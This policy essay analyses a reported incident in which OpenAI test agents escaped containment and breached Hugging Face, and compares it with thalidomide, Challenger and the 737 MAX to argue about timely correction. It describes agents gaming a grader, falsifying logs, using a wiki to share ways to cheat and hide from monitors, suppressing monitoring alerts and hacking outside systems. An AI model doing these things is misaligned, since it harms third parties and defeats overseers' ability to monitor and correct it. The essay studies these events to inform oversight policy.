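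Even so, the review found things that OpenAI's account did not make clear. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and around 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because securing the answers might prevent attacks aimed only at copying them, but agents trying to fool the grader would still have a reason to break into other systems.

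The two reports also seem to disagree about the evidence. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had altered the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the team evaluated. The two teams may have been describing different records, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Anyone who uses these records in court will need to know which parts the agents could have falsified.

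Several people argued that the investigation was not independent. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who said that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that METR's staff would want to stay on good terms with the company. He wanted dozens of investigators with as much time and access as they needed. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

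The investigators partly confirmed Krueger's suspicion. In a footnote, they acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their choices in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their factual claims and conclusions. The findings may be sound and the tone still gentler than it would have been from investigators who didn't need future access.

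They also make a strong case for the arrangement. They arrived eight days after OpenAI's public statement, while the company was still investigating, and received more than a thousand unredacted records. When they complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They thought this set "an excellent precedent". A formal inquiry with the power to demand records might have started months later, after engineers had moved on and memories had faded.

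The investigation set a good precedent for early access but a poor one for scope. The three investigators could check what OpenAI said about its agents, but not why staff had let the test continue on 27 June or who had approved the restart on 7 July. A forum would need to ask those questions to hold the company to account. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, but as an expert assisting its lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings confidential in later lawsuits.

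### California's lawsuit

California had more power to ask such questions. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI for documents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation began in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

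Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the state's demands with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.
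- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment.
- It misled the public by promising strict controls, while a culture that put growth first made the attack predictable.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances because SB 53 did not cover the attack. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. An order to change how the company tests models would probably matter more than either sum.

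OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's technical report, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

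OpenAI has a point about its competitors, because Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations during tests. But that doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable precautions. The statement also cites the independent report as evidence of the company's openness. The report does support the claim that OpenAI shared a lot of information about its agents. But it doesn't rebut the state's main charge, about what people at OpenAI knew and did, because the investigators weren't allowed to look into most of that.

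OpenAI's own technical report gives some support to the allegation about missed signs. It gives much less support to the claim that the attack was predictable, since OpenAI calls it the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company's internal messages from May to July could help a judge decide whether the attack was predictable.

The figure of 80 is harder to interpret. It comes from the state's summary of what OpenAI told it, and a "loss of control" could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is also unclear how many test runs produced the 80 cases. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the list, which would be useful to other developers and regulators even if California lost the case.

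### What OpenAI corrected

OpenAI's own staff made the quickest corrections. They began stopping the hacking tests within hours of the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the main research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, a day after the Reuters story, it halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. The shutdowns had started before the story appeared, so press coverage can't fully explain OpenAI's response.

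OpenAI also changed its rules. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

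The most important of these changes may be that someone now has to justify continuing a test, rather than justify stopping it as in June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to act if staff had judged the alert differently from the one on 27 June.

So far the rule is only an internal policy, which OpenAI can relax when it becomes inconvenient. If OpenAI wrote the rule into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, California would have grounds to sue if the company ignored it.

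One weakness of monitoring is that it depends on models reasoning in a way that people or other models can follow. OpenAI's evaluations of its next model, Astra, found that its written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. In October, according to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI also reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which would keep any rule triggered by an alert from taking effect.

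The pause in training was also narrow. The agents that got into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI stresses that the two models are distinct and had different later training. The technical report describes no pause for Astra, and OpenAI was rolling it out by early September, less than two weeks after the report appeared. OpenAI did shelve one Astra launch in October when the model failed its safety tests. The attack therefore changed how OpenAI ran its tests and stopped one line of research, but OpenAI still moved on to more capable models.

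### If no outside company had been the victim

Hugging Face noticed the attack, had the skill to investigate it and had strong reasons to tell its users. Without such a victim, the public would probably have learned much less, and much later.

OpenAI deserves some credit for contacting Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials and going public the next day. But Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so staying silent would have been very risky. OpenAI's conduct when fewer people were watching is a better guide to its willingness to disclose.

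Nolan describes such a case, in which OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months in 2026. They swapped advice on cheating and hiding from monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but they lacked Hugging Face's resources and audience. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

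OpenAI argued that the wiki episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The second point is fair, since no American law required OpenAI to report the episode. The European Commission did confirm that it had received a report from OpenAI under EU rules, but it would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report came before or after the Reuters story.

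The warnings of May and June support the same conclusion. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw its agents had exploited to the software's maker, but it told the public about the agents' earlier activity only after the Hugging Face attack. The 80 losses of control became public through a lawsuit.

Outsiders sometimes learn about misbehaviour that harms nobody outside the company responsible. METR had documented such incidents in May, though only at developers that had volunteered, and an OpenAI employee could have gone to a reporter. Either route might eventually have revealed that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, but would not reliably have done so within ten days or led 15 attorneys general to write to the company a few weeks later.

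Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, wants legislators to expand reporting laws so that the public hears about the next incident whichever company causes it. To cover a case with no outside victim, such a law would have to define an incident by what the model did, so that an agent taking control of its developer's own systems would count. Under that definition and New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report its 5 July discovery to a regulator by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

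## When correction comes before a decision and when it comes too late

OpenAI's staff had 14 days between an alert in June 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face, and they let the hacking test continue. Managers and regulators in other industries have faced similar choices with lives at stake. Official inquiries later questioned many of those managers and regulators and published their documents, so outsiders know far more about those decisions than about most decisions inside AI companies.

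### Thalidomide, 1960 to 1961

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The drug was already available in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, as her first review.

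A drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that only seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed all the applications, and if a reviewer missed the deadline, the drug could reach the market without any check. But a reviewer could tell the company that its application was incomplete. The company then had to resubmit it with more data, which started a new 60 days.

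Kelsey kept asking for better evidence because she thought Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that the company pressed her constantly, but she held out until researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. It had harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children in 46 countries. The FDA never approved it for sale as a sedative in the United States.

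The Cato Institute (2024) disputes the usual moral of this story, pointing out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide and would probably have approved it eventually, since the animal tests and small trials of the time might well have missed the danger. This seems right, and it makes the delay more important. Kelsey held up the drug until others discovered the harm, using evidence from families in countries that had already allowed it.

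Kelsey controlled whether thalidomide could be sold, but some Americans were already taking it before she decided. *Orphans in the Market* explains that companies could then freely give unapproved drugs to qualified investigators if the label said they were for investigational use. Merrell had sent thalidomide to about 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge.

In 1962, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug application and stopped allowing drugs to go on sale just because the agency had not replied.

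### Challenger, 1986

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the weather would be unusually cold for Challenger's launch the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. The launch was scheduled for about 19 hours later.

That evening Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. One of them told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The managers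 then recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol therefore effectively had a veto and gave it up. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. Several senior NASA officials could also have stopped the countdown, but four of them, including the launch director, testified that nobody had told them of Thiokol's objections.

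The burden of proof had also shifted. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove that it would fail. They could not prove this, partly because hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a much warmer flight, at 75°F. Brian Russell, who worked on the rockets at Thiokol, told The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that such proof was impossible and that the engineers could only say the risk had gone up.

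Concern about the joints went back more than eight years, to a 1977 test in which they opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. A NASA engineer that year called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The shuttle's second flight, in 1981, burned part of an O-ring. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol responded to such damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, and the manager responsible for the boosters waived the restriction six times in a row.

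In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Each time engineers found unexpected damage, they studied it, decided the joint could tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next flight against the last one instead of against the original design, in which hot gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed procedure, so nobody had an obvious moment at which to refuse.

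Vaughan's explanation calls for a different remedy from the commission's. If the main problem was that warnings did not reach senior officials, NASA needed better reporting. But senior officials had already received reports of O-ring damage, which described it as a known problem that was not a concern. If someone had woken the launch director that night, he might have heard only that the experts had discussed an accepted risk and settled the matter. He testified that he would have stopped the launch, but he said so after the accident.

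AI companies face the same temptation. Anthropic's change to its early warning threshold for automated research may have been sensible, as some of NASA's technical judgements were. A company can guard against gradual drift by judging each model against the standard it wrote before it had results to explain away, and by asking an outsider to approve any change to that standard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019

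On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused flight software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Boeing had reason to worry well before the crash. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on wrongly. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

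In December 2018 the FAA's own staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of the fleet. A review board saw the estimate on 11 December. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to finish by July. In the meantime, the FAA relied on a notice reminding pilots how to respond. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes.

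Some arithmetic helps explain the FAA's decision, which looks reckless in hindsight. The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years works out to one every two years for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but only 387 were flying by March 2019. If the risk was proportional to the number of planes, the chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix was about 0.5 × (387 ÷ 4,800) × (7 ÷ 12), or roughly 2%. But the estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If ten in 100 had failed instead of one, the chance would have been about 20%. The 2012 simulator result was the evidence the FAA needed to question that assumption.

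A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, 89 days after the board's meeting, killing 157 people. China, Britain and many other countries grounded the plane within two days, while the FAA said its data gave no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths. Unlike Kelsey, who had required data before a drug could be sold, the FAA required data before it would ground a plane already in use.

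The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, and Republican members called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports. Its dates and documents are therefore more dependable than its judgements of motive. The account also records that Boeing and the FAA each reviewed MCAS after the first crash and found no breach of the rules, so a regulator that checks only for breaches would have had no reason to act.

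### Six conditions for correcting a decision in time

For a correction to arrive in time, the five links of the accountability chain have to take less time in total than the lead time. The three cases suggest what makes this possible:

- a visible decision point, so that people know when to object;
- notice before it, so that they have time to check;
- evidence that outsiders can examine;
- someone with the power to stop the decision;
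- a default that favours waiting, so that uncertainty or silence leads to delay;
- protection from competitors who do not wait.

| Condition | Thalidomide | Challenger | 737 MAX after the first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible decision point | Yes, approval for sale | Yes, the launch | No, the planes simply kept flying |
| Notice | 60 days, renewable | About 19 hours | 89 days from the board meeting to the second crash |
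| Evidence outsiders could check | Partly: the FDA saw the company's data | No | No: the FAA's estimate was internal |
| Someone able to stop it | Kelsey | Thiokol's managers and several NASA officials | The FAA, other regulators and airlines |
| Default that favours waiting | Not in law, but one reviewer could restart the clock | In the usual procedure, but not that night | No |
| Protection from competitors | Yes, the rule applied to every drug company | Little need, though NASA had a tight schedule | Weak, since a grounding would hit Boeing alone |

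Someone had the power to stop the decision in all three cases, so that power is not enough. Advance warning isn't enough either, because the FAA had months of it and still failed, as did Thiokol's engineers, who had hours. The cases differ most clearly in the burden of proof. Kelsey could stop the process by saying she hadn't seen enough evidence, while the engineers and the FAA's analysts had to show that disaster was likely. How easily one person could delay the decision mattered more than the formal default.

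Three cases cannot establish that these six conditions determine whether correction comes before a decision or too late. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the cases cover only three of them. Kelsey may simply have been more stubborn than Lund. The cases are also famous because they ended in disaster or a narrow escape. People rarely write about a launch that managers postponed for a week for no good reason, so the cases are little help in estimating how often these conditions would cause pointless delay. The list is safer to use as a set of questions about a decision than as a law of how organisations behave.

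### Internal deployment has no launch day

When an AI company releases a model, the public knows about the release. Internal deployment can begin with one team trying out a new model and spread until the model is editing the code that trains its successor. As with the MAX, there may be no single moment when anyone has to decide whether to continue. The model is also in use before the formal decision about the product, as thalidomide was when 1,200 doctors received it.

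This gap may soon matter more. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use only. If the companies stop releasing them, the public will lose the one decision point it can see.

In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed what developers should disclose about such models. They would count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work, such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to secret models would miss a public model with special access inside the company. Their proposals cover capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and they would start with four questions:

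- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number. If the proportion falls from 90% in one report to 30% in the next, a director or regulator knows what to ask about. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

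Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports without access to the models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic when a company has billions of dollars at stake in a model. They also warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could make rivals speed up.

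One proposal is a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Its main weakness is timing. When a report follows a change, outsiders learn what has happened but have no chance to object first. The remedy is to require the report a fixed period before a model gets access to sensitive work.

Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model for misalignment before using it widely inside the company. Its later 14-day wait is a real improvement, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a future law is close to the FDA's original 60. But waiting does little by itself. Kelsey's delay worked because doctors abroad were finding the drug's harms in the meantime, so an AI company would need to give outside evaluators the model on the first day of the wait.

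### Anthropic's dropped promise and the competitive trap

The pause commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once made waiting the default, but the company dropped most of them in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by pointing to rivals that were racing ahead. If a careful company pauses, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to study the most powerful models.

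Critics, including the organisers of the Center for AI Safety's statement against the company, saw a safety company abandoning its main safety commitment. They have a good point about timing, because Anthropic already had competitors when it first published the policy in 2023, and the promise was supposed to withstand that competition. Dropping such a promise as a company's models approach the danger it described also looks a lot like NASA raising the amount of damage it would accept.

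Anthropic is still cautious. It delayed a training run in November, and its spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". But "may" means the company decides each time whether to do so. An employee who wants a delay now has to persuade the company, whereas under the old policy she could point to a rule.

A simple game shows why Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model ready and can either wait two months for more tests or go ahead. In each pair of invented numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

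| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A goes ahead** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by going ahead and 8 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A gets 4 by going ahead and 2 by waiting. Going ahead is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had waited. A promise to wait does not help, because each would do better by breaking it. But a penalty of 3 for going ahead would make waiting better in both cases, since going ahead would then bring 7 instead of 8 if the other waits, and 1 instead of 2 if the other goes ahead.

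The leaders of these companies often say that they would gladly wait if everyone else did. If they mean it, perhaps because they fear what an untested model might do, going ahead alone is worth less to them than waiting together. Suppose it is worth 7 instead of 10. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A and going ahead is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when *p* is above two thirds.

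Companies need a penalty in the first game but only enough confidence in each other in the second. Embedded evaluators might provide that confidence by confirming that a rival is waiting. Outsiders can't tell which game the companies are playing, so a sensible arrangement would include both inspection and penalties. The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies, which could agree on a wait that suits them both but is too short for the public.

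### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

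This would meet several of the six conditions. Each limit would be a visible decision point, the default would be to stay below it, and competitors would face the same rule. The main unresolved question is who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If each developer judges its own, the agreement would not be much stronger than the promise Anthropic dropped, though the companies would have made their promises to one another.

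The agreement would also need a measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the words that actually come next in a passage of *N* words, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)^(−1/*N*)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies can estimate a model's perplexity before they train it, because prediction improves fairly smoothly as computing power increases. Kaplan was the lead author of a well-known 2020 paper that showed this. A limit on perplexity could therefore give months of notice, whereas companies can't test hacking ability until the model exists.

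On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate, but he raised three objections to using it as the yardstick:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can make it far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.
- It is easy to game. If a developer altered a model so that it gave every correct word half the probability it otherwise would, its perplexity would double, but the developer could undo the change after the test.
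- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since the limit would not count most of the gains.

The third objection is the most serious. Mills describes reinforcement learning as one of the main sources of danger in the newest models, because these models learn to cheat for higher scores and sometimes get around safety rules to do so. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous even while the official measure stayed within it.

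Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objections are about the measure, and anyone can assess them. They don't rule out a limit. Perplexity could still serve as an early signal that a model needs closer examination, if an outside body then tested the finished model on tasks the developer had not seen. Whether the company could use the model for its own research would depend on the test results, not the perplexity.

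### The lawsuit over slowing down

American competition law makes any such agreement risky. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is speeches. The law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but two executives can say similar things without having agreed on anything. Companies are generally free to lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition. That freedom protects requests like the one that more than 1,300 employees made to the government in July.

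A signed agreement on limits would be much easier to challenge in court than a speech, and even if it were well intended, it might not survive. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, and rejected its argument that the ban protected public safety. An agreement on AI limits would restrict dangerous products rather than prices, but no company's lawyers could promise that a judge would accept the distinction.

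Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of work. Companies can publish safety research and test results without a waiver, as Kaplan did with Anthropic's figures, but they would be unwise to set a joint release date without one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer doesn't stop customers from suing.

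A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another. Drug companies, for example, did not have to negotiate over how long to test thalidomide. But passing such a law takes much longer than signing an agreement, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. The companies therefore still have reason to seek guidance on a narrow agreement in the meantime.

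### The case for correcting mistakes afterwards

Some people think this effort to act early is misplaced. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, than restrict the technology because of speculative risks.

Much of the evidence supports them. People usually repair the damage from faulty software. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials and continued operating after the attack by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitoring. Delay also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. *Orphans in the Market* describes how the FDA had to weigh the risk of approving unsafe drugs against the risk of delaying lifesaving ones. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that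 the law passed after thalidomide had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers have disputed his figures, but waiting for a good drug can still kill people.

Early warnings are also often wrong. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, several times with damaged O-rings, and had come back safely. An official who stopped every launch that worried an engineer would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

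How much these points matter depends on how much of the harm is reversible. A delay is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* × *u* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that waiting would prevent a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, *u* is the share of that harm that nobody could repair afterwards, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Suppose the chance is 10%, the harm is $100 billion and the delay costs $2 billion. If people could repair 90% of the harm, waiting would save $1 billion and would not be worth it. If they could repair only half, it would save $5 billion.

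The argument for acting afterwards is therefore strongest for a model that a company offers through its own service and can switch off. It is much weaker for published weights, or for a model that has helped build its successors. Acting afterwards also depends on someone noticing the harm, which outsiders can rarely do when a model is used only inside the company.

Weak evidence can justify a short delay. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol first suggested delaying it only until noon or later the next day. The NASA manager in charge of the boosters objected mainly to a general rule against flying below 53°F, which he feared might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. NASA could have delayed this one launch until the weather warmed without adopting the rule.

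AI companies and regulators could separate those two decisions in advance. A credible objection from a safety researcher might automatically delay a handover of research to a new model by two weeks. Extending the delay by a month would require an outside evaluator to confirm the problem, and only a regulator or a court could stop the project indefinitely. The first two weeks would give the evaluator time to check the objection, and if it was mistaken, the handover would be delayed no further.
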